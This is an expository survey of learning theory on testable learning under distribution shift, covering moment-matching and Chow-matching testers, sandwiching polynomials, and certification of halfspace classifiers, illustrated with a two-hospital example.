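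TDS learning usually assumes the training distribution is known, but Klivans and colleagues note that the tools of testable learning could remove this assumption. The combined algorithm would test the inputs from both hospitals and would have to accept if both match the target distribution.

### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

The first extension tests an assumption about the labels. Under Massart noise, a halfspace determines the correct label, and each label is flipped with a probability that may depend on the input but stays below some limit under 1/2. The polynomial-time learners of 2023 achieve opt + ε if the noise has this form, but they do not check whether it does. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives a polynomial-time tester-learner for homogeneous halfspaces that must accept if the inputs are Gaussian and the noise is Massart.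 Whenever it accepts, its error is at most opt + ε, even if the noise has some other form. A user can try this algorithm first and run the slower agnostic one only if it rejects.

The limit has to be bounded away from 1/2. At 1/2, the labels are coin flips, so learning is trivial because every classifier has an error of 1/2. But the tester would have to certify that no halfspace does noticeably better than guessing, and Goel and colleagues show that statistical query algorithms need d^Ω(1/ε²) time to do this.

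Researchers also hoped that membership queries, which let a learner choose an input and ask for its label, would make testable learning faster. Queries speed up ordinary learning under the uniform distribution. For rules that depend on only k of d yes-or-no entries, they reduce the time from about d^k to 2^O(k) times a polynomial in d. But Lange and Qiao (2025) proved in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* that a testable learner with queries cannot be much faster than an ordinary agnostic learner without them.

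In their proof, the task is to tell whether a sample's labels follow a rule in the class or are coin flips. This task is about as hard as agnostic learning. They choose a random function, use it to answer all queries, and give the testable learner only the examples whose labels agree with it.

- If the labels are coin flips, the remaining inputs still follow the assumed distribution. The learner must accept, and its classifier does no better than chance on fresh examples.
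- If the labels follow a rule, the remaining examples fit both that rule and the invented answers. The learner must either reject or output an accurate classifier.

The outcome shows which case holds, even though the query answers were random and contained no information about the labels. Lange and Qiao conjecture that queries speed up testable learning by at most a polynomial factor.

Queries can still help make a learner proper, meaning that the classifier it outputs belongs to the class. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* uses them to build proper testable learners for halfspaces and decision trees. It also shows that every testable learner yields a tester for the differences that the class can express.

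In *Relatively Smart*, Dughmi and Pour (2026) judge ordinary learners only against error rates that unlabelled data can certify. For example, suppose there are 10,000 possible inputs and every rule gives at least 9,900 of them the same label. If the inputs are uniform, predicting the most common training label has an error of at most a few percent, even after one example. But if half the inputs came from the 100 exceptions, the error would be about 50%, and ruling this out takes on the order of 100 unlabelled inputs. Dughmi and Pour show that a known algorithm meets their benchmark for every class, up to a constant factor in the error, if it gets roughly the square of the number of examples the benchmark allows.

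Researchers have also applied the approach outside classification. *Safely learning optimal auctions* applies it to mechanism design, the study of how to set the rules of auctions and markets. In *Testable Testing*, Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026) apply it to property testing, where an algorithm queries an unknown function to decide whether it has some property or is far from having it. Their testers may also abstain, but not when the inputs follow the assumed distribution.

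For conjunctions, rules that require several entries to have given values, the number of queries does not grow with d, while a tester that must always answer needs about d^(1/3). For halfspaces, the companion paper *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) reduces the number from about d to about d^(2/3). Monotone functions are again the hard case. About √d queries are enough if the inputs are known to be uniform, but a non-adaptive tester, which fixes all its queries in advance, needs a number of queries exponential in roughly d^(1/4) if it must also avoid wrong answers on other distributions.

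## How can matching moments guarantee low test error?

Klivans and colleagues showed that the moment tests used in testable learning can also be used for TDS learning. But hospital B has no labels, so matching moments must ensure that a classifier fitted to hospital A's labels also works on B's patients.

### The algorithm

The algorithm takes a labelled training sample, an unlabelled test sample, a degree k and a bound M on the size of polynomial coefficients. The training marginal D is known.

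1. For every product of at most 2k input coordinates, compute the average over the test sample.
2. Reject if any of these averages differs from its value under D by more than a small tolerance Δ.
3. Otherwise, find a polynomial p̂ of degree at most k, with coefficients between −M and M, that makes the average of (y − p̂(x))² over the training sample as small as possible. Here y is the label, +1 or −1.
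4. Accept, and output the sign of p̂ as the classifier.

If D is a standard Gaussian, the correct average is 0 for x₁, 1 for x₁², 3 for x₁⁴ and 0 for x₁x₂. Suppose x₁ is age and x₂ is blood pressure, both rescaled. If older patients at B tend to have higher blood pressure, the average of x₁x₂ is above zero and the algorithm rejects, even if each coordinate looks Gaussian on its own.

Step 3 is ordinary linear regression with one column for each product of coordinates. With 20 coordinates and k = 2, the polynomial has 231 coefficients, and the test uses 10,626 moments, one for each product of degree up to 4 (including the constant 1). With k = 4, there are 10,626 coefficients and more than three million moments. The running time is d^O(k), so the method is useful only if a small k is enough.

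### Polynomials above and below a rule

The right k depends on how closely polynomials can enclose the rules in the class. Sandwiching polynomials for a rule f are two polynomials with

p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every input x,

and with a small gap between them under D. In the L1 version, the average of p_up − p_down is at most ε. In the L2 version, the average of (p_up − p_down)² is at most ε. The sandwiching degree of a class is the smallest degree that works for all its rules.

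Take a step function on the line, which is −1 for x below 0 and +1 from 0 onwards, with x Gaussian. The constants −1 and +1 enclose it, with a gap of 2 everywhere. A better upper polynomial, of degree 4, is

p_up(x) = 1 + (√3/2)x − (2/3)x² − (√3/18)x³ + x⁴/9.

From left to right, the upper polynomial falls from large positive values to touch −1 at −√3 (about −1.73), then rises to 1 at the step. It keeps rising to about 1.27, falls back to touch 1 at √3, and increases from there on. The lower polynomial is the same curve rotated 180 degrees about the origin. The gap between the two is 2(1 − x²/3)², which is 2 at the step, 0 at ±√3 and 8 at ±3. The gap averages 4/3 under the Gaussian.

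The gap shrinks slowly as the degree rises, in proportion to one over the square root of the degree. The best pair of degree 76 has an average gap of about 0.4, and reaching 0.1 takes a degree of about 1,250.

The L2 version is stricter because squaring magnifies large gaps. A gap of 100 on one input in 10,000 adds 0.01 to the average gap but 1 to the average squared gap.

The bounds p_down ≤ f ≤ p_up hold at every point, so they hold under every test distribution. Only the average gap between the bounds depends on the distribution, and because the gap is a polynomial, the distribution's moments determine that average. A polynomial that approximates f just on average under D would not be enough, because B's patients might be concentrated where the approximation is poor.

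In the example, suppose the test averages of x, x², x³ and x⁴ equal the Gaussian values 0, 1, 0 and 3. Then p_up averages 2/3 and p_down averages −2/3 over the test inputs, whatever else is true of the test distribution. The average of f lies between these values, so the fraction of test inputs labelled +1 is between 1/6 and 5/6.

Moments up to degree 4 cannot give a narrower range. The three-point distribution with probability 2/3 at 0 and 1/6 at each of ±√3 has the same moments as the Gaussian up to degree 5, and f labels 5/6 of its inputs +1. A test of these moments accepts this distribution even though its total variation distance from the Gaussian is 1.

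### From the training fit to the test error

The proof relies on what Klivans and colleagues call a transfer lemma. Suppose every test moment up to degree 2k is within Δ of its value under D. Then for any two polynomials p₁ and p₂ of degree at most k, with coefficients of size at most M, the average of (p₁ − p₂)² over the test sample differs from its average under D by at most M²d^(4k)Δ.

Multiplying out the square gives a polynomial of degree at most 2k, so its average is a weighted sum of moments that the algorithm has checked. The polynomial has at most about d^(2k) terms, with coefficients of at most about M²d^(2k), and the average of each product of coordinates is off by at most Δ. Squaring doubles the degree, so the algorithm tests moments up to degree 2k even though it fits a polynomial of degree k.

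The same argument fails for absolute differences because |p₁ − p₂| is not a polynomial. For example, if p₁(x) = x and p₂(x) = 0, the absolute difference is |x|. Its average is about 0.80 under the Gaussian but 0.58 under the three-point distribution, even though the two distributions' moments agree up to degree 5.

L1 sandwiching would still guarantee that *some* polynomial predicts well at B, since the average gap between p_up and p_down stays small there. But the learner doesn't have p_up or p_down. It has only the polynomial it fitted to A's labels, and no labels from B to help it find a better one. Testable learning avoids this problem because the labels come from the same patients as the moments. Later TDS learners need only L1 sandwiching because they test averages that involve the learned classifier, and *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) extends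 this to PQ learning.

With L2 sandwiching, the proof needs only the triangle inequality. Define the distance between two functions as the root mean square of their difference, either over the test sample or under the training distribution. As before, f\* is the rule that attains the joint error λ = λ_train + λ_test, where λ_train and λ_test are its training and test errors. Let p_up and p_down be sandwiching polynomials for f\* with an average squared gap of at most ε′, a small constant fraction of ε.

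1. As in the domain adaptation bound, the test error of the classifier h is at most λ_test plus the fraction of test inputs on which h and f\* disagree.
2. Where they disagree, p̂ and f\* are on opposite sides of zero. Since f\* is +1 or −1, p̂ differs from it by at least 1. The fraction of disagreements in the test sample is therefore at most the squared test distance between p̂ and f\*.
3. The transfer lemma doesn't apply to f\*, which is not a polynomial, so the proof goes through p_down. The test distance from p̂ to f\* is at most the distance from p̂ to p_down plus the distance from p_down to f\*. Because f\* lies between p_down and p_up at every input, the second distance is at most that from p_down to p_up.
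4. Both remaining distances are between polynomials. By the transfer lemma, each is at most the corresponding training distance plus √ε′.
5. The training distance from p_down to p_up is at most √ε′ by definition. To bound the one from p̂ to p_down, go from p̂ to the labels, from the labels to f\*, and from f\* to p_down. A wrong label differs from f\* by 2, so the labels are at distance 2√λ_train from f\*. The polynomial p̂ fits the labels about as well as p_down does, or better, so its distance from them is at most about 2√λ_train + √ε′.

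Adding up, the test distance between p̂ and f\* is at most 4√λ_train plus a constant multiple of √ε′. The square of a sum is at most twice the sum of the squares, and twice 4² is 32, so

err(h; test) ≤ λ_test + 32λ_train + ε ≤ 32λ + ε.

This bound covers disagreements in the test sample, and on the order of d^k/ε² test inputs are enough to extend it to the test distribution. Completeness holds because, if the test marginal is D, all the moments of a large enough sample are probably within Δ of D's moments, in which case the algorithm accepts.

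### What the guarantee is worth

If one rule in the class labels both sources perfectly, the bound is ε. With noisy labels, the factor of 32 can make the bound useless. If f\* is wrong on 1% of cases at each hospital, the bound is 33% plus ε. If it is wrong on 2% of A's cases, the bound is above 64%, which is worse than guessing. The factor doesn't apply to f\*'s errors at B, because the learner never fits B's labels. It comes from the squared distances, and L1-based learners, such as the one by Stavropoulos with error λ + ε, remove it.

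The tolerance Δ is also extremely small. Klivans and colleagues set it to ε/(100M²d^(4k)). With 20 coordinates, k = 2, ε = 0.1 and no coefficient larger than 1, Δ is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, and estimating an average that precisely takes more than 10²⁶ test inputs. Δ is this small because the lemma assumes that the errors in all the moments add up in the worst possible way. A hospital couldn't run the test as written, but the theorem does show how the data and computation required grow with d.

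The moment test uses neither the labels nor the classifier, so hospital B could run it once and use the result for many diagnoses, with a separate polynomial for each. But the test also reacts to shifts that cannot matter. If ages vary more at B than at A, the algorithm rejects, even when the correct treatment depends only on blood pressure. The threshold algorithm described earlier avoids such rejections because it checks only the gap.

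### Running times and where the polynomials come from

Klivans and colleagues applied the theorem to five classes. All the learners below work in the agnostic setting and guarantee an error of 32λ + O(ε).

| Concept class | Training marginal | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform on the hypercube | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Intersections of ℓ halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform on the hypercube | d^Õ(ℓ⁶/ε²) |
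| Decision trees of halfspaces, size s and depth ℓ | Gaussian or uniform on the hypercube | d^Õ(s²ℓ⁶/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform on the hypercube | d^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Boolean formulas of size s and depth ℓ | Uniform on the hypercube | d^(√s · O(log(s/ε))^(5ℓ/2)) |

The polynomials for decision trees are the easiest to construct. A decision tree checks one ±1 entry of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. Cutting the tree off at depth k and labelling every cut branch +1 gives p_up, and labelling them −1 instead gives p_down. Both are polynomials of degree at most k, because each path through the cut tree corresponds to a product of at most k factors of the form (1 ± xᵢ)/2. They differ only on inputs that reach a cut branch. A uniform random input reaches any given cut branch with probability 2^(−k), and a tree with s leaves has at most s cut branches,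 so the polynomials differ on at most a fraction s·2^(−k) of inputs. For a tree with 1,000 leaves cut at depth 20, this is less than 0.1%.

Boolean formulas combine yes-or-no entries with logical operations such as "and" and "or". For these formulas, Klivans and colleagues adapted a 2003 construction by O'Donnell and Servedio, which gives a polynomial within √ε/2 of the formula at every input. Shifting this polynomial up and down by √ε/2 gives the two sandwiching polynomials.

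The polynomials for halfspaces come from pseudorandomness, the study of when inputs computed from a short random seed can replace truly random ones. A pseudorandom distribution fools a function if the function has nearly the same average under it as under the true distribution. Bazzi showed in 2009 that matching moments up to some degree is enough to fool a function essentially when the function has L1 sandwiching polynomials of that degree. The three-point distribution is a small example, since the step function's average on it equals the limit set by the sandwiching polynomials. In 2010, Diakonikolas, Gopalan and colleagues constructed sandwiching polynomials of degree Õ(1/ε²) for halfspaces to fool them.

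Bazzi's equivalence covers only the L1 version, so Klivans and colleagues had to use an explicit construction by Gopalan, O'Donnell, Wu and Zuckerman and bound its squared gap. An intersection of ℓ halfspaces is the set of inputs inside all of them. Let hⱼ be 1 inside the j-th halfspace and 0 outside, so the product of all the hⱼ is 1 exactly on the intersection. If each hⱼ has an upper polynomial pⱼ, the product of the pⱼ is an upper polynomial for the intersection.

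If several of the pⱼ were large at the same input, their product would be enormous. In this construction, each pⱼ exceeds 1 + 1/(4ℓ²) only with tiny probability, so Klivans and colleagues could replace the hⱼ with the pⱼ one at a time and show that each replacement adds little to the squared gap. Each pⱼ has degree about ℓ⁵/ε², so the product of all ℓ of them has degree about ℓ⁶/ε².

Moment matching alone cannot improve the exponent 1/ε² for a single halfspace. For example, a distribution on 39 points of the line matches the Gaussian's moments up to degree 77 but puts about 20% of its probability on the point 0. As in the earlier threshold example, a threshold just below 0 and one just above it can both fit the training labels, so whichever label a classifier gives to 0 is wrong under one of them. Matching moments up to degree 77 therefore cannot certify an error below about 20%, and halving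 the error requires about four times the degree. For halfspaces with noise-free labels, learners that combine moments with other tests are much faster.

### Lower degrees for rules that depend on few directions

For more complex rules, the older constructions were far from optimal. They built a separate one-dimensional polynomial for each halfspace and combined these by addition and multiplication. For an arbitrary function of k halfspaces (k is no longer the degree here), this could require a degree exponential in k. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2026), in *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, reduced the degree to polynomial in k by working with the whole region at once.

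The theorem covers rules that depend on the input only through k directions. It also requires a number σ such that, for every distance ρ, a random training input lies within ρ of the rule's boundary with probability at most σρ. For a single halfspace under a Gaussian, σ = 1 is enough. The tails of the training distribution must also fall off faster than exponentially.

The first of the construction's two stages replaces the jump at the boundary with a ramp. The upper ramp is 1 on the positive region and falls to −1 over a distance ρ outside it, while the lower ramp falls just inside it. The two ramps differ only within ρ of the boundary, so they differ with probability at most σρ.

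In the second stage, a classical result in approximation theory, Jackson's theorem, gives a polynomial p₁ that is within ε of the upper ramp everywhere in a ball of radius R. Outside the ball p₁ may fall below the ramp, so the construction adds

p₂(x) = ε · (2|x|/R)^N,

where |x| is the distance from the origin and N is a large even number. This term is at most ε up to distance R/2, but beyond R it is larger than 1 + |p₁|. The sum p₁ + p₂ + ε is therefore above the ramp everywhere. It becomes huge far from the origin, but the thin tails keep the effect on the average small.

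For Gaussian inputs, the resulting L1 sandwiching degree is Õ(σ²k³/ε⁴). An input near the boundary of a function of k halfspaces must be near one of the k hyperplanes, so σ is at most proportional to k and the degree is about k⁵. For intersections of halfspaces, Nazarov's theorem on their surface area gives a σ of about √(log k), which reduces the degree to about k³. The table compares the old and new degrees for Gaussian inputs and ε = 0.1.

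| Concept class | Earlier degree | Degree in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections of k halfspaces | k⁶ | k³ |
| Arbitrary functions of k halfspaces | exponential in k | k⁵ |
| Convex sets in k dimensions | none known | k⁵ |
| Signs of degree-q polynomials in k dimensions | at least doubly exponential in q | q⁶k⁵ |

The older bound in the last row does not depend on k, so it can be better when q is small and k is large. The new bounds for halfspaces also hold for many other training distributions, as long as no narrow band between parallel hyperplanes has high probability. The uniform distribution on the hypercube fails this condition because half of its points can lie on a single hyperplane.

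These degrees become exponents in the running time. For intersections, the new bound improves the dependence on k but worsens the dependence on ε. The moment-matching learner now takes time d^Õ(k³/ε³), where it previously took d^Õ(k⁶/ε²). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is better when k³ exceeds 1/ε, so for ε = 1% it helps with five or more halfspaces. Learners that use L1 sandwiching to get a sharper error guarantee take time d^Õ(k³/ε⁴) with the new polynomials, so for ε = 1% they benefit only with 22 or more halfspaces.

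The running time required may be much lower still. For intersections and the λ + ε guarantee, Stavropoulos derives a lower bound of d^Ω̃(log k + 1/ε) on the running time of statistical query algorithms. This exponent grows only with log k, while the exponents of the known algorithms grow at least with the cube of log k.

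## Can the test be fitted to the classifier that was learned?

The moment test does not use the classifier, so it also rejects harmless shifts. Chandrasekaran and colleagues start from the learned classifier f̂ instead. If f̂ does well at A and the same rule labels both sources, f̂ can do badly at B only by disagreeing with that rule more often on B's patients than on A's. So it is enough to check that, for every rule that could still be true, f̂ disagrees with it no more often on the test data than on the training data.

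### Localized discrepancy

A neighbourhood function N assigns to each classifier f̂ a set N(f̂) of rules in the concept class C. The localized discrepancy from D to the test marginal D′ is

disc(f̂, N) = max over f in N(f̂) of ( Pr_D′[f̂ ≠ f] − Pr_D[f̂ ≠ f] ).

Unlike in the discrepancy distance, one of the two rules is always f̂, and only an increase in disagreement counts. Zhang, Long, Wang and Jordan used a related quantity in 2020 to reduce the number of examples needed for domain adaptation, but they gave no efficient algorithm.

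Suppose N(f̂) contains f\*, the rule that attains the joint error λ, and the localized discrepancy is at most ε. The domain adaptation bound then holds with ε in place of the discrepancy distance:

err(f̂; test) ≤ err(f̂; train) + λ + ε.

In the earlier example, the learned threshold was 0.71 and the training inputs were uniform on [0, 1]. The discrepancy distance was 0.8 both for harmless test inputs on [0.4, 0.6] and for potentially harmful ones on [0.6, 0.8]. If the neighbourhood contains only the thresholds between 0.70 and 0.72, which the training labels still allow, the localized discrepancy is zero for the harmless shift, because these thresholds agree on every input in [0.4, 0.6]. It is 0.04 for the potentially harmful shift, because the thresholds 0.70 and 0.71 disagree on 5% of the test inputs and 1% of the training inputs.

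The result depends on which classifiers the neighbourhood contains. If it contains every threshold, the localized discrepancy for the harmless shift is 0.69, because the thresholds 0.4 and 0.71 disagree on all the test inputs but only 31% of the training inputs.

A small neighbourhood makes testing easy because the tester has few rules to check, but it makes training hard because the learner must guarantee that f\* is in the neighbourhood. In the example, shrinking the range of possible thresholds from 0.02 to 0.002 takes about ten times as many labels. In many dimensions, shrinking the neighbourhood may also take far more computation, and noisy labels can make it impossible. At the other extreme, where N(f̂) is the whole class, f\* is in it by definition and any learner with a low training error will do, but the tester has to compare f̂ with every rule in the class.

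For intersections of halfspaces, Chandrasekaran and colleagues use a small neighbourhood and quickly test how many inputs lie near the classifier's boundary. This test accepts many different test distributions, but its guarantee holds only when there is very little label noise. For classes with sandwiching polynomials, they use the whole class as the neighbourhood.

### The Chow-matching tester

The Chow parameters of a classifier are the averages of its output multiplied by low-degree products of input coordinates. They are named after C. K. Chow, who used them in 1961 to characterize threshold functions of yes-or-no inputs. They also appear in voting theory. When three people vote +1 or −1 at random and the majority wins, the average of the outcome times one person's vote is 1/2, which is the probability that this vote is decisive.

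The tester takes the classifier f̂, an unlabelled test sample, a degree ℓ, an error parameter ε and a bound B on the coefficients of the sandwiching polynomials. It sets a tolerance Δ = ε/(B·d^(2ℓ)).

1. For every product of at most ℓ coordinates, compute its average over the test sample.
2. Run f̂ on the test sample, and compute the average of f̂(x) times each of these products.
3. Accept if all the averages from both steps are within Δ of their values under D. Otherwise, reject.

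For each product, half the sum of the two averages is the contribution to its average from inputs that f̂ labels +1, and half their difference is the contribution from inputs it labels −1. So if f̂ recommends surgery for some patients, the tester effectively compares the patients recommended for surgery at B with those recommended at A, and does the same for the other patients.

Checking the Chow parameters of f̂ can reveal differences that the moments alone do not. The earlier three-point distribution passes a test of moments up to degree 5, although the step function labels 5/6 of its inputs +1 instead of half. If f̂ is that step function, its degree-0 Chow parameter, which is its average, is 2/3 instead of 0, so the tester rejects.

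### Why an accepted test set is safe

Let f be any rule in the class, with sandwiching polynomials p_up and p_down of degree at most ℓ whose average gap under D is at most ε. The proof shows that f and f̂ cannot disagree much more often on the test inputs than on the training inputs.

1. The product f̂(x)f(x) is 1 where the two agree and −1 where they disagree. Its average, the correlation of f̂ and f, therefore satisfies 2·Pr[f̂ ≠ f] = 1 − E[f̂f]. It is enough to show that the correlation is not much lower on the test inputs than under D.
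2. Since f is not a polynomial, the proof replaces it with p_up. The difference p_up − f is between 0 and p_up − p_down, and multiplying it by f̂, which is +1 or −1, does not change its size. So f̂f ≥ f̂·p_up − (p_up − p_down) at every input.
3. The average of f̂·p_up over the test sample is a weighted sum of Chow parameters, and the average of p_up − p_down is a weighted sum of moments. The tester has checked all of them. By the choice of Δ, the first sum is within ε of its value under D and the second is within 2ε.
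4. Under D, the average gap is at most ε, and replacing p_up with f again changes the correlation by at most another ε.

The correlation on the test sample is therefore no more than 5ε below the correlation under D. Moving from the sample to the test distribution can lower it by at most another ε, so the correlation falls by at most 6ε in total and the disagreement rises by at most 3ε. Running the tester with ε/3 in place of ε gives a localized discrepancy of at most ε.

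This proof involves no squaring, unlike the moment-matching proof, so L1 sandwiching is enough and the tester needs no moments of higher degree than the polynomials. With 20 coordinates and polynomials of degree 4, the new tester compares about 21,000 averages, versus more than three million for the moment test.

The last step, from the sample to the distribution, involves only one rule, whose disagreement with f̂ increases the most. That rule depends on the two distributions and on f̂, but not on which test inputs are in the sample, so about 1/ε² inputs are enough for this step, however rich the class is. But f̂ must not depend on the sample either. A classifier that behaves differently on the sampled records than on B's other patients could pass the test and still fail in use, so anyone who has tuned a classifier on B's unlabelled records needs fresh records to test it.

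A single run is sound with probability at least 3/4. To raise this to 1 − δ/2, Chandrasekaran and colleagues run the test a number of times proportional to log(1/δ), each time on fresh samples, and accept if most runs accept. Every run tests the same classifier, so the error bound does not grow as it did in the earlier vote among different classifiers.

### What the change gains

The remaining task is to find a classifier with a low training error. A method from 2008 by Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio fits a low-degree polynomial to the labels by minimizing the average absolute difference instead of the squared one. Sandwiching polynomials show that a good fit exists, and the resulting classifier has a training error of at most opt + ε. With the tester, this gives a test error of at most

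λ + opt + O(ε).

If the best rule is wrong on 1% of cases at each hospital, the bound is about 3%, compared with 33% for moment matching. This tighter bound is the main improvement for halfspaces, intersections of halfspaces and decision trees, since the running times are similar.

L1 sandwiching also greatly reduces running time for other classes. By Bazzi's equivalence, any proof that matching moments fools a class implies that the class has L1 sandwiching polynomials, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues could use existing results from pseudorandomness and had only to add bounds on the coefficients. For Gaussian inputs, these bounds hold automatically. If the average gap is at most 1, then |p_up| is at most 2 on average, and a degree-ℓ polynomial whose absolute value is this small on average under a Gaussian cannot have very large coefficients. They prove a limit of 2(10d)^ℓ.

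Constant-depth circuits benefit the most. These combine yes-or-no entries through a fixed number of layers of "and", "or" and "not" gates. Braverman had proved that matching moments up to a degree polylogarithmic in the circuit's size fools them. For circuits of size s and depth t under the uniform distribution on the hypercube, the resulting TDS learner runs in time

d^(O(log(s/ε))^O(t)).

The moment-matching learner had an extra factor of √s in the exponent, which is 1,000 for a circuit with a million gates. It also covered only formulas, which use each gate's output once, while a circuit can reuse it. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* notes that the best known L2 sandwiching degree for these circuits is still polynomial in s.

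Chandrasekaran and colleagues also give the first TDS learner for degree-2 polynomial threshold functions, which label a point by the sign of a quadratic polynomial. One such function labels points by whether they lie inside an ellipsoid. The learner runs in time d^Õ(1/ε⁹) for Gaussian inputs or uniform inputs on the hypercube. This is polynomial in d for a fixed ε, but for ε = 0.1 the exponent is around a billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. On the hypercube, learning a separate label for each of the 2^d possible inputs is faster unless d is in the tens of billions.

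Any new construction of sandwiching polynomials now extends the tester without changing the algorithm. The polynomials that Klivans and colleagues constructed in 2026 extend it to convex sets that depend on only k directions. For these sets, the tester runs in time d^poly(k/ε) and can handle noisy labels.

The sample sizes are smaller than for moment matching but still impractical. In the earlier example with 20 coordinates and polynomials of degree 2, the tolerance Δ is now about 6 × 10⁻⁷, and estimating the averages this precisely takes trillions of test inputs instead of more than 10²⁶.

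### Training and testing by different parties

The moment-matching learner had to output the sign of a fitted polynomial because its proof relied on how that polynomial was fitted. The Chow-matching tester works for any fixed classifier f̂ with outputs +1 and −1, such as a decision forest, a neural network or a set of rules written by hand, because f̂ enters the calculation only as a factor of +1 or −1. For Gaussian or uniform inputs, the number of samples needed to estimate the Chow parameters of f̂ therefore has a bound that does not depend on how complicated f̂ is.

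This separates training from testing, so a company can train a classifier on A's data with whatever resources it has, and hospital B can test it later. B needs its own unlabelled records, the training error and a way to run the classifier, but not the classifier's internal workings or A's labels. B can estimate the reference values by drawing inputs from D, which is known, and running the classifier on them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues say this separation is useful to people who want to check a large pre-trained model using much less computing power than its developer had.

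Even with the separation, the Chow-matching tester takes time d^O(ℓ). B also has to recompute the Chow parameters whenever the company updates the classifier, but can reuse the plain moments.

The classifier need not belong to the concept class, but the guarantee still depends on the class through λ. Some rule in the class must do well at both hospitals, and every rule in it must have low-degree sandwiching polynomials under D, with bounded coefficients. Suppose a neural network has an error of 3% at A, and some halfspace labels every case at both hospitals correctly. If the tester accepts with ε = 1%, the network's error at B is at most 4%. But if the best halfspace is wrong on 20% of A's cases, λ is at least 20%, so the certified bound on the network's error at B is at least 24%, however accurate the network is there. This is likely in practice, since people often choose a neural network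 because simpler rules fit badly. A richer class can reduce λ, but it usually requires higher-degree polynomials and therefore a slower test.

The tester also keeps a weakness of moment matching, since it is guaranteed to accept only when the test marginal is exactly D. Suppose one input in a million has a first coordinate of 100 and the rest follow a standard Gaussian. The total variation distance is about one in a million, but the average of x₁⁴ rises from 3 to about 103, and the tester rejects. *Iterative Chow Filtering* points out that the 2024 result does not extend to tolerant testing, which must accept such small shifts. It removes this limitation by discarding individual test points.

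## What does it cost to certify a single halfspace?

Without distribution shift, learning a halfspace from perfectly labelled examples takes polynomial time. The moment-matching learner also certifies its classifier on new data, but it takes time d^Õ(1/ε²). Klivans and colleagues showed that certification can be much faster, with a running time that depends on where the hyperplane lies among the training inputs. Polynomial time is enough if the hyperplane passes close enough to their centre that both labels are common. If it lies so far out that nearly all the training labels are the same, the best known algorithm takes time d^O(log 1/ε).

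The table gives the best known running times for Gaussian training inputs.

| Halfspaces | Labels | Bound on test error | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | noisy | O(λ) + ε | polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| General, both labels common in training | perfect | ε | polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| General | perfect | ε | d^O(log 1/ε) |
| General | noisy | λ + opt + ε | d^Õ(1/ε²) |

With arbitrary training inputs, certifying one halfspace is at least as hard as learning an intersection of about 1/ε halfspaces, as Klivans and colleagues later showed.

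### Homogeneous halfspaces

A homogeneous halfspace labels x by the sign of v·x, where the unit vector v is its direction. Two halfspaces whose directions form an angle α disagree on two opposite wedges, each of angle α. A Gaussian input is equally likely to point in any direction, so it falls in one of the wedges with probability 2α/2π = α/π. A classifier that nearly agrees with the true rule on the training inputs must therefore have nearly the same direction. The probability of disagreement is also proportional to α, up to constant factors, for every isotropic log-concave distribution, where isotropic means having mean zero and identity covariance.

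The algorithm has four steps.

1. On part of the labelled sample, run a known polynomial-time learner for noisy halfspaces. It outputs a direction v̂ with a training error of O(opt) + ε.
2. Estimate the training error of v̂ on the rest of the labelled sample, and set an angle θ in proportion to it.
3. On the unlabelled test sample, test whether every halfspace within angle θ of v̂ agrees with it on most inputs.
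4. Reject if the test rejects. Otherwise, output the sign of v̂·x.

The test in step 3 comes from testable learning. If it accepts, every halfspace at an angle α ≤ θ from v̂ disagrees with v̂ on at most a fraction Cα of the test sample, where C is a constant. If the test inputs are isotropic log-concave, the test accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose v̂ is wrong on 2% of hospital A's cases, and f\*, the rule that attains the joint error λ, is wrong on 1%. The two disagree on at most 3% of the training inputs, so for Gaussian inputs the angle between them is at most 0.03π, or about 0.094 radians. If the test accepts, they disagree on at most a fraction 0.094C of the test sample, so v̂'s error rate there is at most 0.094C higher than f\*'s. In general, the test error is O(λ) + ε, and the whole algorithm takes time polynomial in d and 1/ε.

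This test also accepts many distributions that moment matching rejects. Suppose the coordinates are Gaussian at A but uniform at B, with the same mean and variance. Their fourth moment is 1.8 at B instead of 3, so moment matching rejects. The angle test accepts with high probability because the uniform distribution is log-concave.

### Checking every nearby halfspace at once

The test doesn't have to check each of the infinitely many halfspaces within angle θ of v̂. If an input lies at distance s from the hyperplane of v̂, a halfspace tilted by θ can label it differently only if the input's coordinate in the direction of the tilt is at least s/tan θ in absolute value. For s = 0.1 and θ = 0.01, that is about 10. Few inputs have a coordinate that large if the average squared coordinate is close to 1 in every direction.

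Gollakota and colleagues base two checks on this fact. The first counts the test inputs in a strip around the hyperplane. The second computes the largest average of (u·x)² over all directions u, a standard eigenvalue calculation. Suppose 8% of the test inputs lie within 0.1 of the hyperplane, the same share as for Gaussian inputs, and the largest average is 2. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 2/10² = 2% of the inputs have |u·x| ≥ 10 for any given direction u. So any halfspace within 0.01 radians of v̂ disagrees with it on at most 8% + 2% = 10% of the test sample.

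For Gaussian inputs, the actual disagreement is only 0.3%. The bound is loose partly because it treats every input outside the strip as if it lay on the strip's edge. In their later work on universal testers, Gollakota and colleagues obtained a bound proportional to the angle, again from the largest eigenvalue of a single matrix. One way to get such a bound is to use a much narrower strip and give each input outside it a weight of tan²θ/s², so that distant inputs count less. For Gaussian inputs and θ = 0.01, this gives a bound of about 1.6%.

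The sharper test needs far more data than the simple one. Its theorem requires about d⁴/(θ²δ) test inputs, which is at least 10¹² for d = 100 and θ = 0.01. The simple test needs several thousand, ignoring constants.

### The disagreement region

When the labels are perfect, the learner can instead use the disagreement region, as in the earlier threshold example. This region is the set of inputs on which the rules that still fit the data disagree. The idea comes from active learning, where a learner chooses which inputs to have labelled and can skip any input outside the region because its label is already known.

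For homogeneous halfspaces, the region of possible disagreement is easy to check. If the true direction is within angle θ of the learned direction v̂, the two halfspaces can disagree on an input x only if |v̂·x| ≤ |x| sin θ, where |x| is the distance of x from the origin. The learner counts the test inputs that satisfy this inequality and rejects the test sample if there are too many.

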